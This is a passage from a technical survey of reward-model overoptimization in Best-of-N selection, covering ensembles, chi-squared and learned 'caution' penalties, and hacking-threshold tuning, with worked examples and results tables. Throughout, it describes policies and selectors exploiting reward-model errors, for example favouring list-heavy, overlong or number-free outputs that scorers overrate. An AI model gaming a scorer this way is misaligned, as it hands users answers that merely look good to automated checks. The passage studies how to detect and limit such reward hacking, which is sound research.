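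Matching also changes how answers are scored, because the researchers gave each final answer the average score of all the solutions that reached it. A common answer's score is averaged over many solutions, while a wrong answer that appears once keeps whatever score its single solution received. The Best-of-N row in the table seems to use these averages too, so it may be more likely to select a wrong answer with an unusually high score than ordinary Best-of-N, which would judge a common answer by its highest-scoring solution.

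MBR-BoN can be seen as a softer form of counting for texts that don't match exactly. If U is 1 for answers with the same final number and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is the answer's frequency, and the rule adds β times that frequency to the score. This fails in the three-answer example, because the good answer needs β above 2.0 to beat the exploit but below 0.5 to beat the ordinary answer. A frequency bonus keeps growing as an answer becomes more common, which helps mediocre answers most, while a threshold treats all answers that pass it the same.

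### Rare answers can be right

An answer's low probability makes its score less trustworthy, but does not show that the score is wrong. On a hard problem, the correct solution may appear only once in 1,000 draws. The MATH-500 results give weak evidence that filtering can remove correct answers. At k = 10, three fewer of the 500 problems were solved when the threshold rose from 0.005 to 0.011, presumably for this reason. That difference is too small to establish how often this happens, and problems that the base model solves only once in several hundred attempts would be a harsher test.

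Common errors cause the opposite problem. If the exploit in the three-answer example made up 2% of draws, it would pass the 1% threshold, and with many samples the rule would return it almost every time. The bound reflects this, because an error of 1.0 on 2% of answers raises ε_RM² from 0.001 to 0.02, which weakens the guarantee. But the scores are the same either way, so the selector cannot detect that the guarantee has become nearly worthless.

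Ichihara and colleagues cite the weak correlation between likelihood and Eurus's scores as a reason the likelihood penalty failed. A penalty could still help without that correlation if the scorer's large overestimates fell mostly on unlikely answers. Testing that would mean comparing likelihood with the scorer's error rather than with quality.

*Best-of-Majority* justifies its frequency filter by arguing that answers the base model rarely gives are also rare in the reward model's training data. This may not hold when the two models were trained on different data. AceMath-7B-RM was trained on solutions written by several language models, so an answer that Qwen3-4B rarely gives may be common in the reward model's training data. Conversely, an error that Qwen3-4B often makes could be missing from that data and still pass any frequency filter. Yu and colleagues' penalty avoids this mismatch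 by measuring how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model itself.

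## Reward-model ensembles: disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task with different random seeds or different data. Disagreement among their scores measures the scorer's uncertainty, rather than how rare an answer is under the base model. The models should give similar scores where the training comparisons determine an answer's score. Elsewhere, each score depends partly on chance differences in training, so the models tend to disagree, and a selector can treat a wide spread as a reason for caution.

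### Combining the scores

In the three-answer example, suppose three reward models score the exploit 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and all three score the good answer 0.8 and the ordinary answer 0.4. The selector's choice depends on how it combines these scores.

| Rule | Good | Exploit | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.83 | Exploit |
| Median | 0.80 | 1.00 | Exploit |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.50 | Good |
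| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.80 | 0.81 | Exploit |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.60 | Good |

Unlike the mean and the median, the minimum and the two penalised means are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers their scores. The variance penalty is too weak here, since the good answer wins only if the penalty's weight exceeds 0.6. That threshold depends on the units. If scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the variance would be 100 times as large but the gap between the means only ten times as large, so the threshold would fall to 0.06.

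Averaging the ensemble's scores keeps the three answers in the order that a single scorer gave them, so Best-of-N still peaks at an expected true reward of 0.763 and then declines towards zero. With the minimum score, Best-of-N reaches 0.792 with 38 draws and approaches 0.8 as N grows. If all three ensemble members score the exploit 1.0, every rule in the table selects it.

The minimum score is a valid lower bound on an answer's true reward whenever at least one ensemble member does not overrate that answer. When this holds for the chosen answer, the lower-confidence-bound argument shows that its true reward is below a good answer's by at most the amount by which the lowest score underrates the good answer. In the example, even the lowest score overrates the exploit by 0.5, so the bound fails, and the rule works only because 0.5 happens to be below 0.8.

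Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so each ensemble member may add its own constant to its scores for all answers to a prompt. These constants don't affect the ranking under the mean, but they can change the ranking under the minimum. If the third member's scores were all 1 higher, it would give the exploit 1.5 and the good answer 1.8. The minimum would then be 1.0 for the exploit and 0.8 for the good answer, so the exploit would win. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps every member's scores centred near zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which takes a minimum over several models during preference training, instead subtracts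 an average over recorded responses to the same prompt.

### How much of the error disagreement reveals

Write r̄ for the mean of the members' scores r_i on one answer. Then

(r̄ − r*)² = average of (r_i − r*)² − variance of the r_i.

For the exploit, the members' average squared error is 0.75 and the variance of their scores is 0.056, so the squared error of their mean is 0.694. Disagreement accounts for only about 7% of the members' squared error. If all three members give 1.0, their average squared error is 1 and the variance is zero. Averaging removes the part of the error that the variance measures, and an error shared by all members doesn't add to the variance.

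The same identity shows why a plain mean can help. Suppose each of k members has mean squared error ε², and let ρ be the average product of two members' errors divided by ε². The mean then has a squared error of

ε² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ).

With five members and ρ = 0, the mean squared error of the ensemble's average is a fifth of ε², and the regret floor √(C · ε_RM²)/4 falls by more than half. With ρ = 0.8, the error is 84% of ε², and the floor falls by only 8%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) weights each model in an inference-time ensemble by its quality and its correlation with the others. Its experiments are only a proof of concept.

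Pessimistically scoring each answer by the ensemble's minimum instead of its mean can make the estimate worse when members disagree equally about every answer. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the mean's standard deviation is 45% of a single member's, and the minimum's is 67%. The minimum is also lower on average, but by the same amount for every answer, which does not affect the ranking. Using the minimum helps only if members disagree more about the answers they overrate.

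### Five seeds and a simulated judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in the set-up that Gao and colleagues had introduced, which uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the labels. In one version of the data, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

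Each ensemble had five members, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. With 44-million-parameter scorers, these differences were enough that some seeds led to overoptimisation and others did not. Validation loss did not predict which seeds would lead to it, and the scorer with the highest loss was one that avoided it.

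Coste and colleagues ran Best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples on 1,000 prompts. With the 44-million-parameter scorers, all three combination rules (the mean, the minimum and the mean minus half the variance) raised the final gold score above the average for single scorers, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean but not under either pessimistic rule. Most of the evidence comes from the noisy case, because the team found overoptimisation difficult to observe at these sample sizes with clean labels.

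Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a reward model's score, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels and 12,500 samples, answers chosen by the 44-million-parameter ensemble beat those chosen by single scorers 57.8% of the time using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty. Nearly all the gain therefore came from having five scorers, and pessimism added about half a percentage point. Pessimism added more with the smallest scorers, where the win rate was 61.3% with the variance penalty and 57.7% with the mean.

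Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself and can push it towards whatever the scorer overrates. Neither taking the minimum score nor penalising variance eliminated overoptimisation on its own, but each did when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With the 7-million-parameter scorers and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean score won 50.8% of comparisons against policies trained on single scorers. The minimum won 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%, with standard deviations of three to four points.

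Disagreement among the ensemble members during training helps explain the gap. With noisy labels, disagreement rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same process in training reasoning models, where a policy that maximises the ensemble mean soon finds responses that some members overrate and others do not.

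Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth usually changed little. Most reasonable weights on the variance also worked, and taking the minimum reward across the members requires no weight.

The simulated judge is the main limitation, as it was for Gao and colleagues. Coste and colleagues print sample answers as signs of good quality, but one of them, from a policy trained with the variance penalty, places Seattle's airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

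### Different pretraining, different errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether ensemble members that share a pretrained model differ enough to expose one another's errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. One kind of ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and the other combined five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

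The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Selection also inflated the scores. Picking the best of 64 answers raised the average score by 2.21 when measured with the scorer used to pick them, by 1.96 with other scorers that shared its pretraining, and by 1.68 with scorers that had different pretraining. Checking with scorers that shared the same pretraining therefore exposed less than half as much overestimation (0.25) as checking with scorers that did not (0.53).

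The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected answer beat an ordinary answer from the base model, according to a larger T5 reward model. Best-of-N used 64 samples for summaries and 32 for helpful dialogue replies.

| Task and scorer size | Single scorer | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean − std. dev. | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
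| Summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining seed helped in every row. Pessimism helped only with the smallest summary scorers, and elsewhere the plain mean did best. In the 3-billion-parameter dialogue case, even the mean over fine-tuning seeds beat the minimum over pretraining seeds.

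These results provide little evidence about large N, where pessimism should matter most. An answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 draws appears in only about 6% of sets of 64 draws. The larger T5 judge learned from the same preference data as the scorers, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest scorers, prompting PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge. Ensembles again did significantly better than single scorers on both tasks, but ensembles with varied pretraining did significantly better than those with varied fine-tuning only on summaries.

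Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the base model and exposed more failures. With the smallest summary scorers, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger judge's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single scorer. Averaging scorers with different pretraining seeds reduced the decline but did not prevent it, with the score falling from −0.34 to −0.82.

### Errors that every member shares

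Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the policies' outputs had drifted far from the preference data after reinforcement learning. In each case, policies trained with the ensemble drifted as did those trained with its individual members. About half of the dialogue policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the source. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

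The proposed explanation is that ensemble members may all extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small changes in training change how a member classifies an answer. But if longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, all five members may give a very long one a high score, and their agreement then looks like low uncertainty.

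Best-of-N can only choose among the base model's own answers, so shared errors of this kind should grow more slowly under selection than in training. A larger N still makes them more likely, but this part of the study does not measure how fast they grow.

### Cheaper members and Bayesian scorers

Varied pretraining takes a lot of compute because each member needs its own pretrained model. Fine-tuning several copies of one model takes much less, but still requires storing and running every copy. Yu and colleagues object that even this is impractical, since a good reward model can take similar resources to a base language model and organisations typically train only one per domain.

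An ensemble needs much less memory and computation when its members share most of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten output layers, or heads, to one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so one pass through the model produces ten scores. The ensemble takes up about 9.34 GB, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten separate models, and the heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three such heads reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning compared with a single scorer.

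This saving may reduce the ensemble's diversity. Heads on a frozen model all use the same features, so none can score two answers differently if those features don't distinguish them. The standard training loss is also convex for linear heads, so heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons will agree wherever the comparisons determine the score. They can differ only on combinations of features that the comparisons never varied.

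Low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices inside an otherwise frozen network, let members differ in their features as well. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found ensembles of adapters more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Averaging several members' weights produces one scorer that takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it leaves no disagreement to measure.

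A Bayesian reward model estimates the spread without training separate members. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to LoRA weights. It first finds the best-fitting weights, then measures how sharply the fit worsens as they change, and treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution around the best fit. To first order, the variance of an answer's score is

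gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g lists how much each weight affects that score and H is the curvature of the loss. The variance is large when the score depends on weights that the training data barely constrain. Best-of-N can then mark the answer down, as it would for disagreement in an ensemble.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a random quantity and updates its distribution from a few example preferences supplied with the prompt. According to the paper, Lou and colleagues (2025) improved Best-of-N selection with a scorer that separates uncertainty caused by differences in people's tastes from uncertainty caused by too little data. This separation matters for pessimism because the scorer hasn't necessarily overrated a popular answer that some people dislike.

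Eisenstein and colleagues point out that fine-tuning ensembles and analytic methods based on the finite sample of preferences both capture the uncertainty left by that sample, but miss the uncertainty in the features learned during pretraining. A Laplace approximation around one fine-tuned model would seem to miss it too.

An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, prompts its judges in several ways and accepts a verdict only if it is unanimous. This works for collecting training data, where doubtful cases can be dropped. A selector has to return an answer, so it would need a fallback, such as an ordinary sample from the base model.

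### Disagreement compared with coverage

The table extends the made-up example to five cases. In each, the good answer makes up 10% of draws, at least two of the three scorers give the top-scoring answer 1.0, and the ordinary answer makes up the rest. The entries are expected true rewards. The ensemble column uses Best-of-N with 1,000 draws and the minimum of the three scores. The chi-squared column uses the exact policy for one of the scorers that give 1.0, with β = 0.02. The last column applies the chi-squared rule to the minimum score.

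| Top-scoring answer | Ensemble | Chi-squared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, 0.1% of draws, one scorer gives 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Worthless, 0.1% of draws, all give 1.0 | 0.294 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Worthless, 2% of draws, one scorer gives 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| Worthless, 2% of draws, all give 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Excellent (true reward 1.0), 0.1% of draws, all give 1.0 | 0.926 | 0.804 | 0.804 |

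The chi-squared penalty protects against a rare exploit even when all the scorers are wrong. However, it also blocks most of the benefit of a rare excellent answer, which the ensemble returns whenever one is sampled. The ensemble does better against a common exploit if one member gives it a low score. When an error is common and all the scorers share it, the ensemble gives no protection and the penalty gives only some. The list-writing habit may be such an error. If a base model wrote lists 8% of the time, the rate in the preference data, a policy that wrote only lists could have a coverage coefficient as low as 12.5.

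The chi-squared rule works with a single scorer, even one the user cannot retrain, but it requires tuning β. Taking the minimum over an ensemble requires no tuning, but it requires several scorers whose scores are comparable. Unless the members share a network, an ensemble of five also requires five scoring passes per answer, or 62,500 passes for 12,500 samples.

The main studies provide no direct evidence on whether ensembles or the chi-squared rule works better for selection. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues published before the chi-squared rule existed. Yu and colleagues include no ensemble in their main experiments, and Hsu and colleagues test the chi-squared rule but leave ensembles to future work. The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty as well as a pessimistic ensemble.

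## Caution: a learned penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, sets a separate penalty for each answer, as an ensemble does, but needs only one reward model. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be worse on answers unlike those it trained on, so a large error marks an answer as unfamiliar. The selector subtracts that error from the answer's score.

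### Curiosity with the sign reversed

The idea comes from online reinforcement learning, where a learner needs an incentive to visit new situations. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues applied a technique called curiosity to this problem, in which the learner predicts features of the next situation and receives a bonus equal to its prediction error. Burda and colleagues simplified this in 2018 with random network distillation (RND), which trains a predictor network to reproduce the output of a target network with fixed random weights in the situations the learner visits. The predictor's error shrinks in familiar situations and stays large in new ones, so the learner gets a bigger bonus for visiting new ones. The target's output can be meaningless as long as it is fixed and easy to compute, so that errors come mostly from lack of practice.

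In offline selection, nobody grades a surprising answer afterwards, so Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty. They also need to train the predictor only once, whereas an online learner has to keep updating it as it explores. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the predictor's errors detect unfamiliar inputs well enough for pessimism. Yu and colleagues cite one paper with negative results and two with some positive results. None of the three papers used features from a pretrained model.

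In caution, the target T(x, y) is the hidden state at layer L of the frozen reward model, a list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its score. The predictor P_θ trains on the base model's own answers to a set of prompts, minimising the average of ‖P_θ(x, y) − T(x, y)‖². The selector then returns the sampled answer with the highest value of

r̂_LCB(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P_θ(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

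With λ = 0, this is Best-of-N. LCB stands for lower confidence bound, but the prediction error is not in units of reward, so the formula gives a true lower bound only if λ is large enough.

Training the predictor requires prompts but no human judgements. Yu and colleagues used at most 5,000 examples and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At selection time, the reward model already computes T when it scores an answer, so the main extra computation is one pass through the predictor. They estimate that the penalty takes the same order of computation as the score, whereas an ensemble of five separate models needs four extra scoring passes. Unlike the chi-squared rule, caution requires access to the reward model's internals.

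### When the good answer is unfamiliar too

In the three-answer example, suppose the ordinary answer has an unfamiliarity of 0.1 and the exploit has 1.0. The table gives the penalised scores for two cases, first where the good answer is as familiar as the ordinary one (0.1) and then where it is as unfamiliar as the exploit (1.0).

| Answer | Score | Unfamiliarity | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
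| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Good, if familiar | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Good, if unfamiliar | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A familiar good answer beats the exploit at any λ above about 0.22. λ has no upper limit, because the ordinary answer carries the same penalty as the good one. At λ = 0.3, the expected true reward is 0.792 with 38 draws and approaches 0.8 as the number of draws grows. On the harder prompt, the likelihood penalty needed an almost exact β. The same λ works there because the learned penalty on the good answer does not grow as that answer becomes rarer.

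If the good answer is unfamiliar, the exploit scores 0.2 higher at every λ. When the sample contains all three answers, the method selects the exploit at λ = 0.3 and the ordinary answer at λ = 0.7, and it does not select the good answer at any λ. Caution therefore depends on good answers looking more typical than exploits in the features the predictor learns.

### Results on three benchmarks

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them mainly with OASST, an open reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training problems, then tested it on GSM8K's test problems, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Peak" is the best result at any N, and "final" is the result at N = 512.

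| Selection by | GSM8K peak | GSM8K final | MATH-500 peak | MATH-500 final | BigBench-Hard peak | BigBench-Hard final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Best-of-N) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

At N = 512, caution beats Best-of-N by 9.6 points on GSM8K. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is the relative difference between caution's peak of 82.6% and Best-of-N's final 71.5%. A developer who could tune N for both methods would gain 3.3 points from caution, which the paper reports as 4.2%. Yu and colleagues also write that caution improves steadily with N on GSM8K, but in their table its accuracy falls 1.5 points between its peak and N = 512, a much smaller decline than Best-of-N's.

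Yu and colleagues also ran the chi-squared rule and two other softened versions of Best-of-N on GSM8K, and they report that caution resisted the decline better. Adding caution to any of these rules gave about the same stability as caution alone. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of pessimism, but it covers one dataset, and they do not say how they set the chi-squared rule's β.

### How strong the penalty is, and what it needs

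The experiments used a weighted average instead of the formula above. The team rescaled scores and penalties to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then gave the penalty a weight w and the score a weight 1 − w. This ranks answers the same way as setting λ = w/(1 − w). The appendix gives the main weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. It was probably 0.8, since a weight of 0.2 reached only 72.5% at N = 512. A weight of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4, so an answer whose penalty is one standard deviation larger than another's needs a score four standard deviations higher to make up for it.

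The next table gives GSM8K accuracy for different weights. In the "random features" columns, the features come from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, as in standard RND.

| Weight on the penalty | Final, reward-model features | Final, random features | Peak, reward-model features | Peak, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
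| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| 1.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |

With random features, the penalty recovers at most 3.7 points at N = 512 and lowers the peak at every weight. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features must carry information relevant to the task.

Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones with the same depth and width (0.127 against 0.24 to 0.28), but their final accuracy was lower (78.4% to 80.2% against 81.3% to 82.2%). According to Yu and colleagues, the likely reason is that a powerful predictor reproduces the features well even on unfamiliar answers, so there is little error to detect them by. The paper gives no margins of error for these runs, and some of the gaps are about a percentage point. Taking the features from the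 tenth layer instead of the second raised final accuracy from 77% to 84%, but that test used only 100 problems, so each one counts for a percentage point.

### Reward error or answer format?

On GSM8K, the penalty alone provides 8.8 of the 9.6 points that caution gains over Best-of-N at N = 512. This is surprising for a lower confidence bound, which should correct a score and so be of little use without one. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model to the penalty makes selection worse, and on BigBench-Hard it halves the final accuracy. Yu and colleagues explain that learned shortcuts dominate the reward model's scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on, while a preference for familiar patterns keeps selection stable.

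The scorer seems poorly suited to these tasks. Yu and colleagues call it only "OASST DeBERTa", but it is probably the model described in OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*. OpenAssistant lists four training sets for that model, covering web-based question answering, summaries, synthetic instructions and dialogue, and none is devoted to mathematics. The model picks the better answer 99.88% of the time on the synthetic set, and OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern reveals which answer is better.

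These training sets also weaken the link between familiarity and reliable scores. The predictor learns what is typical from the base model's answers, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, though ideally they would reuse the prompts that trained the reward model. A reward model trained on little mathematics can be unreliable even on the kind of GSM8K answer that the predictor rates as most typical. Using the reward model's own features therefore removes only part of the mismatch between the base model and the reward model, which also affects frequency filters.

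Answer format could also explain the results. The prompt required the model to end with its final number after "####". In the paper's case study, the reward model's top answer out of 1,000 to a problem about laundry was wordy and wrong and lacked that ending, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a problem about a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the ending from 976th to first. Of the six sampled answers printed in the case studies, the three that the reward model overrates are all wrong and omit the ending, and the three that the penalty favours are all correct and include it. These examples therefore cannot show whether the penalty favours answers for being correct or for following the format.

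Yu and colleagues come close to this explanation. They write that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some don't follow the required format, and that the penalty alone at least filters out the badly formatted ones. This raises measured accuracy only if the grader rejects some correct answers for their format.

The low scores on the harder benchmarks fit this account. LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* lists the same base model at 48.9% on MATH-500, while no selection rule here exceeded 13.6% at any N, including N = 1. There is no such gap on GSM8K, where the predictor trained. NVIDIA's *Model Information* gives 77.7% with eight worked examples in the prompt, close to the results above. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, so guessing would do far better than 1.7%. If the grader looked for the GSM8K format on every benchmark, choosing the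 answers most like GSM8K answers would raise accuracy without improving reasoning. Other causes are possible, such as the 1,024-token limit on answers or a different way of extracting results.

Following the requested format is part of the task, but a one-line text check can enforce it without a neural network. A fair test would first discard every answer without the required final line, then compare caution with Best-of-N on the rest. The paper's baselines include neither this filter nor majority voting, which, like the penalty alone, favours typical answers and uses no scorer. A second useful test would measure whether the penalty predicts the size of the scorer's error among correctly formatted answers. The experiments are good evidence that caution reduces the decline on GSM8K but, without these tests, weak evidence that it does so by detecting the scorer's errors.

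### A theorem about linear rewards

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats Best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer to a fixed prompt is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers that depends only on the part of the answer in a familiar k-dimensional subspace V. The score equals the true reward plus an error, which is a weighted sum of the answer's components in the unfamiliar directions, at right angles to V. The proof treats the familiar and unfamiliar parts of an answer as independent.

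The target is a random network, either linear or with one hidden layer, and the predictor has the same design but different random starting weights. The predictor trains only on answers that lie inside V. Training on them cannot change its response to the unfamiliar directions, so there it keeps its starting weights, which differ from the target's. For the linear version, the difference between the two outputs is

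(W₀ − W*) · y_⊥,

where W₀ holds the predictor's starting weights, W* the target's weights, and y_⊥ is the unfamiliar part of the answer. With a wide enough network, the size of this difference is nearly proportional to the length of y_⊥, so the prediction error measures how far an answer lies outside V.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward and ρ the standard deviation of the score's error divided by σ. Let M_N be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about √(2 log N) for large N. The best answer in the sample then has an expected true reward of σ · M_N, and the answer that Best-of-N returns has

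σ · M_N / √(1 + ρ²).

Best-of-N therefore loses a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, while caution with a suitable λ loses at most an amount that does not depend on N. Since M_N grows without limit, caution's loss becomes negligible by comparison, and its lead over Best-of-N eventually grows in proportion to √log N.

This is the case of independent normal noise that Gao and colleagues considered, in which the true reward of Best-of-N never falls as N grows. The theorem shows that a penalty can recover the lost gain, but it does not model the decline that caution is meant to prevent.

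The advantage can also require a very large N. Suppose σ and ρ are both 1, N is 512, the penalty measures the length of y_⊥ exactly, and λ is 1, the smallest value the theorem allows here. The best answer in the sample has an expected true reward of about 3.0, and Best-of-N gets about 2.15. With only one unfamiliar direction, caution gets at least 2.8. With 100 unfamiliar directions of equal variance, and a score error that depends on just one of them, caution gets only about 1.9. The length of y_⊥ then depends mostly on directions unrelated to the error, so the penalty mainly adds noise.

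The theorem's assumptions also differ from the experiments in two ways. The theorem covers random targets, which helped little on GSM8K. It also assumes the predictor trains only on data from the subspace where the scorer is right, whereas the real predictor trained on ordinary base-model output, including exploits. Among 5,000 such answers, an exploit that makes up 0.1% of draws would appear about five times, and one that makes up 2% would appear about 100 times. The predictor might then learn to reproduce the common exploit's features, which would remove most of the penalty on it.

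## Hedging and Best-of-Tails: how much pessimism to apply

Every rule so far has a setting that controls how pessimistic it is, such as N in Best-of-N, β in the chi-squared rule or the weight on Yu and colleagues' penalty. The best setting depends on how inaccurate the scorer is on the answers it ranks highest, which varies between scorers, base models and prompts. HedgeTune uses answers with known true rewards to choose the setting. Best-of-Tails adjusts the selection rule for each prompt, using only the scores of the sampled answers.

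### Soft Best-of-N

Both methods cover soft Best-of-N, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues proposed in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It draws N answers and returns answer i with probability

exp(r̂_i / β) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j / β).

When β is very large, soft Best-of-N picks at random from the sample, which is the same as ordinary sampling, and when β is near zero it becomes Best-of-N. For a fixed β, the output approaches the KL-penalised policy as N grows. In the three-answer example, 1,000 draws with β = 0.09 give an expected true reward of about 0.71, against 0.294 for Best-of-N. However, Best-of-N with 38 draws reaches 0.763, and soft Best-of-N requires tuning both N and β rather than N alone.

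### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues describe each answer by its score percentile u, as in the derivation of the KL formula. Let T(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Since Best-of-N has density N · u^(N−1), its expected true reward is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ T(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while the expected score and the KL divergence keep rising. For Best-of-N, it is the N at which the derivative of V is zero:

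∫₀¹ T(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The bracket is positive for roughly the top 1/N of answers and negative for the rest. Raising N moves probability from the rest to those top answers, and at the threshold this shift stops raising the average true reward. In the three-answer example the solution is N = 37.7, which matches the peak at 38.

For soft Best-of-N with a fixed N, the condition is that the covariance between true reward and score percentile within a sample is zero on average, with each answer weighted by its probability of selection. Lowering β further would favour higher-scoring answers that are no better.

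The paper also has a theorem that V has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for the lowest-scoring 90% of answers, 0 for the next 9%, 1 for the next 0.99% and 0 for the top 0.01%. V then falls from 0.46 at N = 1 to 0.24 at N = 18, climbs to about 0.945 near N = 480 and falls again towards zero. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the weaker result that V has no more turning points than T. So if T has a single peak, V has at most one turning point, but if T has several turning points, V may have more than one.

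### HedgeTune and the labels it needs

HedgeTune solves the threshold condition numerically. It takes a set of answers with scores and true rewards, converts the scores to percentiles, replaces the integral with a sum over the answers, and finds the zero with a standard method such as bisection. For Best-of-N, it rounds the result to a whole number. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest getting the true rewards from a language model judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every sample.

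The labelled answers must include the scorer's rare mistakes. In the three-answer example, a set of 1,000 labelled answers has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. True reward then appears to rise with score across the whole range of scores, so the condition has no solution and drawing more samples always seems to help.

The same procedure can tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant that Khalaf and colleagues introduce. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs Best-of-N with that many samples. Since μ can be any positive number, it allows finer adjustment than N, which must be a whole number. The output's KL divergence is also at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same expected percentile, so the trade-off between the two is close to optimal.

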